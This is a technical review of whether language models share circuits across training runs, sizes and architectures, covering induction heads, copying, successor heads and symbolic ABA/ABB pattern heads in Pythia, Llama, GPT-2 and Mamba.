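The Pythia models share a design and a training dataset but vary in size, and their developers saved many checkpoints during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for four tasks through training in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One task was indirect object identification, and another was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The other two concerned pronouns and subject–verb agreement. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of edges that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance.

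Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of training, and the heads involved appeared at similar times. For example, name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. But the heads filling these roles changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over when heads lost their roles, and the model's performance stayed roughly level.

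To test whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues examined indirect object identification in more detail. In the circuit they found, some heads detect which name has been repeated, a second group uses this to steer the name movers away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name. For each step, they calculated

effect of disabling the expected heads / effect of disabling everything that could feed into that step

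This ratio was generally above 50% in all the models tested, which ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, and above 70% for the final step. It did not change suddenly when individual heads swapped roles.

This is some of the best evidence for weak universality in language models, because the researchers intervened on the models and traced the connections between components. The match is still partial, since a ratio of 50% leaves half of the effect to other components, and Pythia-160M did not use one type of repetition-detecting head that the larger models did. Circuit size also tended to increase with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, might give a different result.

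### Models from different families

Successor heads are one component that recurs across model families. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes them as heads that turn a token into the next one in its sequence, such as Monday into Tuesday or 1 into 2. To test a head, the researchers pass a token's vector through only the first MLP block and the head's read and write weights, then check which tokens the result favors. The head passes for "Monday" if it favors "Tuesday" over every other day. To count as a successor head, it must pass for more than half of the tokens in a set that includes numbers, days, months and letters.

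Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion weights. In Pythia-1.4B, they found ten features that track the last digit of a token's place in its sequence. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "172" and "February". When they fed one of these features to the successor head, it favored tokens whose last digit was one higher. They observed similar number representations in other models.

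The paper describes its evidence as support for a weak form of universality, and that seems right. The path from token to output is a small circuit that has the same function in each model family. But the test assumes that the head is already attending to the right token, so it doesn't show how each model directs the head's attention. Other models could do this with different components.

Researchers find larger differences when they compare whole circuits across model families. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small does most of its number comparison, on tasks like the one about the war, in two attention heads. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, spreads the same work over five heads and an MLP component near its output. That component also contributes to subject–verb agreement, so it is not specific to numbers. In indirect object identification, Tigges and colleagues found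 that heads that lower the probability of names already mentioned hurt performance in the original GPT-2 circuit but help it in Pythia. Both findings fit the low congruity scores that Sun and Toneva found between these two families.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for three models of about a billion weights, whose circuits for composed tasks differed. It suggests that researchers may do better to look for regularities within a class of models than to transfer a particular circuit between models. One possible regularity is that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP weights for each token, build these circuits on previous-token heads, but this hypothesis is so far based on one such model.

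### Two code models and two programming languages

Models from different families differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what causes a difference in their circuits. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) narrowed the possible causes by testing two code models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, on both Python and Rust. A pattern that appears for both languages but in only one model probably comes from the model, while one that appears in both models probably comes from the language or the task.

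Wilam measured 58 grammatical concepts in Python and 57 in Rust. For the "for" loop, Wilam used one set of prompts with real loops and another with the word "for" in places such as comments and text strings. Units counted as specific to the concept if they were active on all the loops but not on the word alone. The concept fraction is the number of these units divided by the number of all units active on the loops.

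Largely the same concepts had high fractions in both models. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. In both languages, concept-specific units were most prominent around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, but around layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The models also differed in how the number of active units grew with depth. For simple keywords such as "import" and "break", Qwen had an early spike at layers 2 and 3, whereas DeepSeek had almost no active units until layers 10 to 12.

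Wilam concludes that what models represent is universal but how they organize the computation is not. The study supports the claim about computation better than the claim about representation. The models share a ranking of concepts by how many units they devote to each, which could happen even if no unit in one model did the same job as any unit in the other. Wilam also notes that the fraction of units depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, a property of the language that any competent model would have to reflect.

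These "circuits" are also sets of MLP units with no connections between them, so they are closer to shared features than to shared circuits. Wilam tested their causal role in only one of the four combinations, Qwen on Python. Disabling the units had the predicted effect by a clear margin for four of seven concepts, and the layers where this worked were close to the band where the concept fractions peaked. That supports the location for Qwen, but the location for DeepSeek is less certain because Wilam applied the same activation threshold to both models. If typical activations grow at different depths in the two models, some of the gap could come from the threshold.

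### A similarity of 52% to 82%

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, report high similarity between whole circuits in different model families, with circuits for modular arithmetic 52% to 82% similar across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. For each model, they trained a separate network to express the MLP computations in terms of features, then traced how the features influenced one another. They matched features between models by the correlation of their activations and measured similarity as the intersection over union of the circuits' edges.

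Uddin and colleagues caution that 18% to 48% of the structure differs, and that calling such circuits universal would need much broader evidence. Their method also leaves out attention heads, which a transformer needs to bring together two numbers from different positions, so the circuits are missing a step that the task requires.

There are also problems with the numbers themselves. The paper's detailed results for modular arithmetic range from 0.68 to 0.82, and 0.52 appears only for a different task, working out what a pronoun refers to. The 0.82 is for two Llama models, so the scores between families are 0.68 to 0.73. It is also hard to reconcile with the sizes of the circuits. The paper lists 3,412 edges for the smaller Llama model and 8,923 for the larger. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, the overlap would be

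3,412 / 8,923 ≈ 0.38

A score of 0.82 is possible only if the comparison used different circuits or counted several edges as one. Until someone explains this, the scores are weak evidence.

A reliable score of 0.7 between models would still need to be compared with the overlap between repeated searches in a single model. *CircuitKIT* (2026) found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 for whole components, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found 0.385 for edges. A score of 0.7 would suggest a real difference between models if the component baseline applied, but would be surprisingly high relative to the edge baseline.

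### Different architectures

The evidence for similarity across architectures is mostly about features. Counting single units misses features that a network spreads over several units. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover such features. They are small extra networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that two studies from that year, by Lan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, found highly similar features in models of different architectures, sizes and training regimes. The review still calls the universality of features an open question, and describes the results for circuits as mixed.

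These findings are compatible with the low share of universal units, since two networks can represent the same feature in different combinations of units. But they depend on first matching features between models, and as Wilam points out, each model gets its own dictionary and the method doesn't determine which entries correspond. Similar features are also little evidence that the connections between them are similar. Comparisons of circuits across architectures are rarer, although researchers have found that Mamba, a language model architecture without attention, has circuits for repeating earlier patterns that resemble those in transformers.

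A high similarity score may also arise without a shared mechanism. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compares transformers with two types of recurrent network, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when inputs that one network represents similarly are also represented similarly in the other. On a task with nested brackets, the two recurrent types scored 0.90 with each other but only 0.55 to 0.68 with the transformer. But moderate similarity between architectures persisted even when all the networks performed near chance. Networks that have not learned a task can't share a mechanism for solving it, so the similarity must have come from something else, such as the structure of the inputs.

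### Shared training data

Training data could explain much of the similarity between models. Numbered lists are common on the web, so any model trained on web text can predict better if it learns to count upwards. Gould and colleagues found that successor heads do help with numbered lists in training text. The recurrence of these heads may therefore reflect what people write more than any general tendency of neural networks. Similarly, Tigges and colleagues note that each task appears as often in one Pythia model's training data as in another's, which could explain why the models learn the tasks at similar times.

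Strong universality applies only to models trained in similar ways, so similar training data doesn't count against it. But GPT-2, Pythia and Llama were all trained largely on overlapping kinds of text, so the circuits they share may not appear in a network trained on something quite different.

Data can also make networks look more alike than they are. Researchers compare activations on the same inputs, and Olah and colleagues noted a weakness of such correlations, which is that different detectors can be active together. Gurnee and colleagues' random-mixing baseline does not remove this problem. Interventions are less prone to it because they test what a component does, not just when it is active.

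None of the studies above isolates the effect of training data, which would require training the same architecture on different data and comparing the circuits. The comparisons across seeds and Pythia sizes keep the data the same, while the comparisons across families change it along with the architecture, tokenization and training settings.

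## Do models share a circuit for copying?

Skip connections copy a vector without any training, so copying is informative only where they are absent or aren't enough. A plain MLP has no skip connections, so it needs weights that pass a number through its nonlinear units unchanged. A transformer's skip connections carry a vector forward only at its own position, so repeating a name from earlier in a text requires attention heads that have learned to move that information to the current position.

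### Copying a number through an MLP

The function that replaces negative numbers with zero is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A single ReLU outputs 0 when it receives −3, so it can't copy that number by itself. Two units can, if one receives x and the other receives −x:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For x = 5 this gives 5 − 0 = 5, and for x = −3 it gives 0 − 3 = −3.

A student project from 2022, *mathematical circuits in neural networks*, derived small ReLU networks for basic functions by hand and looked for pieces that recur. The list includes this identity circuit, a version that flips the sign, and a subtraction circuit. The project's network for the minimum of two numbers consists entirely of pieces that also appear in networks for simpler functions. One can see how this works from the fact that the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them. Four units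 can compute it:

min(a, b) = ½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)]

With a = 3 and b = 5, this is ½(8 − 0 − 0 − 2) = 3. The terms with a + b are the identity circuit, which carries the sum through the nonlinear layer, and the other two terms give the gap between a and b.

Three units are also enough:

min(a, b) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) − ReLU(a − b)

This network also contains an identity circuit, but the circuit copies a instead of a + b. No pair of units in the network carries the sum. Both networks therefore contain the identity motif, although the circuits around it differ.

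A network can also copy without the motif. If the inputs never fall below −10, a single unit can do it, as ReLU(x + 10) − 10. The weights can vary as well, since an incoming weight of w and an outgoing weight of 1/w cancel out. A commenter on the project asked whether regularization, a penalty on large weights, would push them towards 1, which the author had not tested. This seems likely if the penalty is on squared weights, because w² + 1/w² is smallest at w = 1. But the penalty would not determine the number of units, because two units that each carry half of the value, with incoming and outgoing weights of √½, incur the same total penalty as one unit with weights of 1.

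Universality concerns the circuits that training finds, but networks derived by hand show only which circuits are possible. The paper checks its results in code but lists training methods that "more reliably produce optimal, interpretable models" as a next step, which suggests that ordinary training does not always find these networks.

### Where a head attends and what it carries

An attention head uses separate sets of weights to choose where it attends and what it carries. For the vector xᵢ at the current position and the vector xⱼ at a position it can see, the head calculates

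score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

where W_QK combines the query and key weights. A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

to the residual stream at position i, where W_OV combines the weights that read a value and write the output.

Elhage and colleagues show that this separation can produce errors. If a single head in a one-layer transformer makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the information it moves from "keep" doesn't depend on which token receives it.

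The separation is useful for studying copying, which depends only on what the head carries. To express this in terms of tokens, one multiplies W_OV by the embedding W_E, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding W_U, which turns vectors into scores for the next token:

M = W_U W_OV W_E

Each column of M lists how attending to one token changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, M has 2.5 billion entries. If M were a positive multiple of the identity matrix, the head would promote only the token it attended to. No ordinary head can do this, because everything it carries passes through a small number of dimensions, often 64 or 128. Heads can therefore copy only approximately, and they tend to promote similar tokens too.

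### The eigenvalue test

M has billions of entries, too many to read individually, so Elhage and colleagues summarized it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a mixture of tokens that M maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture promotes the same mixture. A random matrix has roughly equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, along with many complex ones, so a strong skew towards positive values is unlikely to arise by chance. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied.

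However, a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still not copy. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, a head's matrix could have the rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4). Attending to A lowers A's score by 1 and raises B's by 3. Attending to B lowers A's score by 2 and raises B's by 4. This head promotes B whichever token it attends to, yet its eigenvalues are 1 and 2. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3. Positive eigenvalues therefore mean that tokens promote themselves on average, but individual tokens may not.

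It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that carry some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, but not the words themselves. This helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. The eigenvalue test also ignores attention, so a head could pass it but rarely attend to anything worth copying. A stronger case for a copying head combines the eigenvalues with evidence of where the head attends and what happens when researchers disable it.

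### How heads compose

A copying head in a one-layer model has only crude information about when to copy. It can attend to tokens that often follow the current one, but it can't detect how they were used earlier in the text. That requires the output of a head in an earlier layer.

Elhage and colleagues used the weights to measure how strongly that output can affect the later head's query, key or value. For the key, the formula is

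‖W_QK W′_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W′_OV‖)

where the prime marks the earlier head and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A high value means that the later head's keys read from the part of the residual stream where the earlier head writes. The formula for queries uses the transpose of W_QK, and the one for values uses W_OV in its place. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape.

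When two heads compose through the value, they form a virtual attention head with the product A A′ as its attention weights and the product W_OV W′_OV as its matrix. If one head attends to the subject of a clause and another to the previous clause, a model could combine them to retrieve the subject of the previous clause. Composition through queries or keys gives no such product, because it acts through softmax. *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (O'Neill, 2025) treats stacked attention layers as composition in a category, but only for their linear parts, excluding softmax.

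### The induction circuit

The best-known circuit for copying in transformers completes the pattern "A B … A" with B, and it depends on key composition. For example, if a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the circuit predicts "Dursley", assuming each word is a single token.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Dursley" attends one position back. It writes into the stream at "Dursley" that the preceding token was "Mrs".
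2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. The query matches the key at "Dursley", because that key now contains "Mrs".
3. The induction head attends to "Dursley" and copies it, which makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

The circuit has a composition step, in which the previous-token head's output feeds into the induction head's key, and a copying step, in which the induction head promotes "Dursley". It also tests for sameness, since the query has to match a key that holds the same token. The symbolic induction heads that Yang and colleagues describe apply a similar rule to abstract roles instead of particular tokens.

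Chained facts need a different type of composition. The previous-token head affects only where the induction head attends, and the word "Dursley" never passes through it. Two models could share the induction circuit and still use completely different circuits to get from Taq-i Kisra to Iraq to Baghdad.

Elhage and colleagues originally reported that the only significant composition in one two-layer model was through keys, with a single previous-token head. They later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of this composition. The corrected diagram still shows that connection, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. A circuit of this kind could match on a longer stretch of text.

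Some models may use a different circuit, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports evidence of one in GPT-2. There, a head in an earlier layer attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one in its query, so the head attends to "Dursley". This circuit composes through the query and doesn't need a previous-token head. It works only if the model stores positions in the residual stream, which GPT-2 does and the other models in that paper do not. How a model encodes positions can therefore affect which circuit it can learn.

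### Induction heads in 34 transformers

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) is still the broadest survey of how often this circuit recurs. It covers 34 transformers, including ordinary language models with 13 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers gave each model a sequence of random tokens twice. They defined an induction head as one that, during the repeat, attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's score. The test is demanding because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with random tokens.

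Induction heads formed in every model with at least two layers, and in none of the ordinary one-layer models. They appeared abruptly, mostly within the first 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, but worse at predicting some tokens. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, for example, the first mention of Mrs Potter became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

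The researchers also tested the explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

where training sets s between 0 and 1. This gives a head the preceding token without the help of another head. One-layer models then showed the same jump in their use of context, and two-layer models showed it earlier. What matters, then, is that the key contains the preceding token, and a previous-token head is just one way to get it there.

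The survey defines induction heads by what they do, so it doesn't establish that the circuits match. The researchers could not trace the wiring in models with MLP blocks. They disabled heads one at a time in the small models, in more than 50,000 tests, but not in the full-scale ones. They also trained each model only once, so the survey can't show whether two seeds would give the same circuit. It does offer some evidence on training data, because the same transition occurred in a second set of small models trained only on books instead of a mixture of web pages, books and code.

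Later research extends the causal evidence to larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights on synthetic token sequences. Disabling all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance accuracy, while disabling the same number of other heads had little or no effect. The 3-billion-weight model lost most of its ability but still did better than chance. It may have had another way to do the task, or the search may have missed some relevant heads.

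### Copying without attention

Mamba is a harder test of whether the circuit recurs because it has no attention heads. Each Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each token. Before the update, a short convolution mixes the current token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a Mamba model of 130 million weights with Pythia-160M. The two models have the same tokenizer and training data, which rules out two common explanations for any difference between them.

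They traced how Mamba predicts B after "A B … A" by patching in activations from sequences in which A or B was different. They used 128 random sequences at each of five distances between the two As, from 8 to 128 tokens. Patching the memory of layer 17 just before the second A lowered B's score by 8.1 to 10.2. A drop of 8 makes B about 3,000 times less likely relative to a token whose score stays the same. Patching layer 20 lowered B's score by 0.7 to 2.0, and patching layer 12 lowered it by about 2 at the two longest distances. The other layers had almost no effect.

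Next, they patched the inputs to layer 17's memory one position at a time. Only patching the position just after B mattered, lowering B's score by 9.1 to 16.8. They then patched the convolution's inputs. Changing A at its own position lowered B's score by 8.3 to 11.4, and changing B at its own position lowered it by 9.1 to 15.2. The convolution therefore combines A and B one step after B, and the layer stores the combination until A appears again.

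In both architectures, the model links B to the token before it and later uses that token to retrieve B. Wang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is the same. The components differ, since Mamba uses a convolution where the transformer has a previous-token head. Mamba thus resembles the transformers with mixed keys, which also combine neighboring tokens without a separate head. Mamba also stores the link one token later than a transformer, which stores it at B. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay when Mamba identified indirect objects, and they could not explain it, because the architecture would allow Mamba to store B immediately.

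This is good evidence for weak universality because it comes from interventions and covers two very different designs. It is less complete than the transformer account, because the patching shows where information about A and B enters the memory but reveals less about how the model uses the second A to select the right item from it. Wang and colleagues also describe their comparison of the circuits as qualitative, with one model of each type and no measure of the circuits' similarity.

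One study used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Pythia and Mamba, then matched each Pythia feature to the most closely correlated Mamba feature. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. Copying circuits need information about individual tokens, but these matches don't show that the two models use it in the same way.

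### Copying tokens and copying concepts

A transformer can copy a familiar word one token at a time, or it can retrieve the meaning of the whole word and then spell it out. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate attention heads for these two routes in four language models with about 7 or 8 billion weights.

Their test used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing". Each prompt contained random tokens followed by such a word, and then the same random tokens and the word's first token again. They took each head's output at the position just before the word's second appearance, patched it into a run where the first half of the prompt was different, and measured how much this raised the probability of the word's second token. A head that raises this probability has carried information about more than the next token, and Feucht and colleagues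 call it a concept induction head. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the effect on the next token.

The top heads on the two measures overlapped little. Token heads attended to the token they were about to copy, while concept heads attended to the end of the word, where models tend to gather its meaning. Feucht and colleagues also checked whether concept heads simply copy several tokens at once. For random sequences, the largest effect on the second token was at most a third of that for real names, so concept heads seem to copy meaningful units.

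They then disabled the highest-ranked heads of each kind by replacing their activations with averages. In Llama-2-7b, disabling token heads ruined nonsense copying but left translation intact. Disabling concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect nonsense copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either intervention, because the remaining route was enough. The results were similar in two of the other models and less clear in Pythia.

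Disabling 32 token heads made the models paraphrase text they were asked to repeat verbatim. Llama-2-7b turned "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" into "I have caught myself many times borrowing". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a shorter, equivalent form. The concept route preserves meaning but not exact wording, so it is an identity map only if words with the same meaning count as the same object.

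This complicates comparisons between models. Two models could copy English equally well while relying on different routes, and disabling one route might have no visible effect in either model. Nonsense tokens isolate the token route better than ordinary words do. The 75 copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia came from prompts made of ordinary words, so they may contain parts of both routes.

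The routes also partly overlap. Feucht and colleagues found heads that attend both to the next token and to the end of the word, and some of OLMo-2-7b's top concept heads scored highly for token copying earlier in training. The 2022 survey describes a head in its largest model that follows a sentence across English, French and German but also repeats random tokens. That head's copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally, perhaps because later layers have to turn its output into the right word.

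### Does repetitive text explain the similarity?

Text repeats itself, so any good predictor will learn to copy. Induction heads may recur only because copying helps models predict text, in which case finding the behavior in many models would be weak evidence that they share a circuit. The benefit of copying is certainly large. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that a model could get the right token by copying what followed an earlier match for 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion training tokens, or 31.7%.

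The paper also introduces a way to reduce this pressure. It trains two models with a billion weights each and leaves those positions out of the training loss for one of them. That model still reads repetitive text but gets no direct reward for predicting the repeats. Comparing the two models can show how much induction heads depend on the reward. To learn whether the reward also determines the wiring, researchers would have to train several models under each condition and compare their circuits.

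The objection is correct that shared behavior is weak evidence of a shared algorithm, because models can repeat text in more than one way. GPT-2's position-based mechanism and the concept heads are both examples. But two experiments provide evidence beyond the fact that both models copy. When the mixed-key experiment changed how easily a head could obtain the preceding token, the use of context changed as predicted. The patching in Mamba located the step that links B to A.

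The usefulness of copying may also help explain why the algorithm recurs. To find what followed an earlier "Mrs", a transformer needs either a key that contains the preceding token or a query that points one position past the earlier match. Since there are few ways to do this and the benefit is large, separately trained models should often arrive at the same one. Olah speculates that this pattern is general, with many universal circuits that each reduce the training loss. Induction heads fit this idea well, since a bump appears in the loss curve when they form.

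This explanation doesn't extend to strong universality. A reward for copying favors any circuit that copies well, but it doesn't favor one head over another in the same layer, or three induction heads over five. If the heads that copy can change within a single training run, as Tigges and colleagues saw with name movers, two runs are unlikely to end with the same copying heads, even if both use the same algorithm.

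## Do models share a circuit for recognising sameness?

Induction heads test for sameness, but researchers can study this test more directly with ABA and ABB patterns. The third item repeats the first in ABA and the second in ABB. The items are arbitrary and change from one example to the next, so a model can learn only which positions hold the same item.

The task comes from research on infants. In a 1999 experiment, 7-month-olds heard two minutes of syllables in one pattern, such as "ga ti ga". They then heard new syllables in both that pattern, such as "wo fe wo", and an unfamiliar one, such as "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the 16 infants attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern. The experimenters concluded that infants can learn algebraic rules, and argued that a popular type of neural network could not.

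Later studies have weakened the evidence for this result. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) pooled 63 experiments and found a much smaller average effect. *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) closely repeated the original experiment and did not find the effect. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested 839 infants in 30 laboratories, and the data from the 650 who could be analyzed gave strong evidence of no effect. The task is still useful for studying neural networks, because language models clearly can do it.

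### Three kinds of attention head

Yang and colleagues studied the task in Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads. One of their prompts consists of the lines "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest" and "ks ^ ixe ^", and the correct continuation is "ks". The model got 95% of such prompts right. They propose that it solves them in three stages.

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third item of each finished example with the items before it. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac". It mainly carries back the position of the match, and little about the token itself. Its output therefore means "same as the first item", or role A, for "iac" and "ptest" alike.
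2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third items of the finished examples. They predict that the missing item also has role A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads use this role to find "ks" in the unfinished example and copy it.

Only the first stage tests for sameness. The second carries the result to where the model uses it, and the third is a form of copying.

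Symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads in how they choose where to attend, and they are mostly different heads. An induction head that matched roles instead of tokens would attend to earlier places where the preceding item had the same role. Yang and colleagues tested for this with four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB, which separate the role of the preceding item from an item's position in the example. The symbolic induction heads' queries and keys correlated more strongly with position (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding role (0.33 and 0.29). Across all the model's heads, scores for symbolic induction and ordinary induction were almost unrelated (r = 0.11).

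### Separating a token from its role

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues patched activations between prompts that differ in either roles or tokens, but not both.

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Other rule (ABB) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Same rule, last tokens swapped | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

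The first two prompts have the same answer and the same third items, but "iac" has role A in one and role B in the other. If a head carries only the token, patching its output at "iac" from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it carries the role, the patch should make the model follow ABB and answer "ixe". Patching at the third items finds symbol abstraction heads, and patching at the end of the prompt finds symbolic induction heads.

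For retrieval heads, the researchers patched from the third prompt into the first, again at the end. The role of the missing item is A in both, so only a head that carries the token should change the answer to "ixe". In every case, the score is

(lead of "ixe" over "ks" after patching) − (lead before patching)

A head counted only if its score exceeded a threshold set so that the probability of even one head in the model passing by chance was below 5%. Few heads passed, and their layers followed the predicted order.

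They then disabled heads one by one, starting with the highest scores. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. With low-scoring heads from the same layers, or random heads, they had to disable almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect.

The outputs of the first two kinds of head also contain some information about the tokens, so the roles are not perfectly abstract. But a linear classifier trained to read the role from these outputs was right more than 98% of the time on prompts with entirely different tokens. The heads may also carry something simpler than a role. In this task, role A always means "same as the first item", so a pointer to a position would work equally well. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) compares the task to a three-column table with a copy operation.

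### The same stages in other models

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching in 12 more models, for a total of 13 from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. With ten finished examples, every model outside the GPT-2 family was nearly perfect, and each had all three kinds of head in the same order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

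Wessel independently found the three stages in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, the last of which Yang and colleagues had not tested. The stages were detectable after a single example, even though Gemma then got only 17% of ABA prompts right. Patching in the heads' activations from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 88%. When Wessel gave Gemma an unfinished pattern with no examples, patching 16 of its 208 heads raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 56%. The same prompt gave the ABA or the ABB answer depending on where the activations came from. The later stages therefore work even when the prompt contains nothing for the first stage to compare.

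Wessel's results also show that heads that pass the same test in three models can differ in what they carry. If symbolic induction heads carry only a role, their activations should transfer equally well whether or not the prompts share tokens. In Llama they did, raising ABA accuracy to 83% in both cases. In Gemma, activations from a prompt with different tokens had only 69% of the effect of those from a prompt with shared tokens, and in Qwen only 52%.

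These replications show that the models have heads with similar jobs in a similar order. Neither study traced the connections between individual heads, so they leave open whether the heads are equally numerous or connected in the same way. Even within Llama-3.1 70B, the sequence of stages recurs, but the heads involved depend on the task. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages for letter-string analogies, such as changing "i j k" to "i j l", but a head's symbol abstraction score on that task was only weakly related to its score on ABA and ABB (r = 0.20). For analogies between words, the correlation was 0.08.

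### Small networks trained from scratch

Large language models learn from such varied text that it is hard to tell why they develop these heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks only on the pattern task. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two items of a second, such as "tok13 tok49 tok49 tok7 tok22", where the answer is "tok22". Their standard network was a transformer with the GPT-2 small architecture.

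The first stage reappeared in three first-layer heads, identified by patching, that attend from the third item to its match and produce similar outputs for different tokens under the same rule. The other two stages did not reappear. Li and Webb conclude that the network stores both items of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream at the last position. In their account, it then rotates the stream by an amount that depends on the rule, so that the correct item ends up in the part that determines the output.

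A simplified version with two numbers shows how this can work. Suppose that the stream stores the items as (a, b) and the output reads only the second number. Under ABB, the network leaves the vector alone and reads b. Under ABA, it makes a quarter turn,

(a, b) → (−b, a)

and reads a. Llama first determines the role and then retrieves the matching token. The small network brings both tokens together first and then selects one. The two methods give the same answers and both depend on a sameness test, but they use its result differently.

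The evidence for the rotation is weaker than the evidence for the first stage, because Li and Webb did not intervene on the rotation itself. They trained a linear classifier on prompts with one rule to tell whether the first of the two items was the answer, then tested it on prompts with the other rule. In the first five layers, the classifier followed the item's role, so it was always wrong on the other rule. From layer 7 onwards, it followed the answer and was always right. This fits a gradual rotation, as do the paths that the activations take through the layers, but other ways of selecting an item could produce similar patterns.

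The simpler task may explain why the later heads are missing. In Llama, symbolic induction heads combine evidence across examples, but this network is given only one finished example, so it has nothing to combine. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, would produce the missing heads, but they have not tested this.

### Flip rate and the diversity of the data

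To compare many networks, Li and Webb needed a measure that doesn't depend on finding particular heads. For each layer, they averaged the residual stream at the third item over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Then they took a new ABA prompt and changed the stream at that position, in every layer at once:

z → z − (ABA average) + (ABB average)

For ABB prompts, they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer the other rule requires. A high rate means one fixed change works for many different tokens, so the network must store the rule in a form largely independent of the specific tokens.

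| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules (100 tokens) | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Tokens tied to one role in training | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

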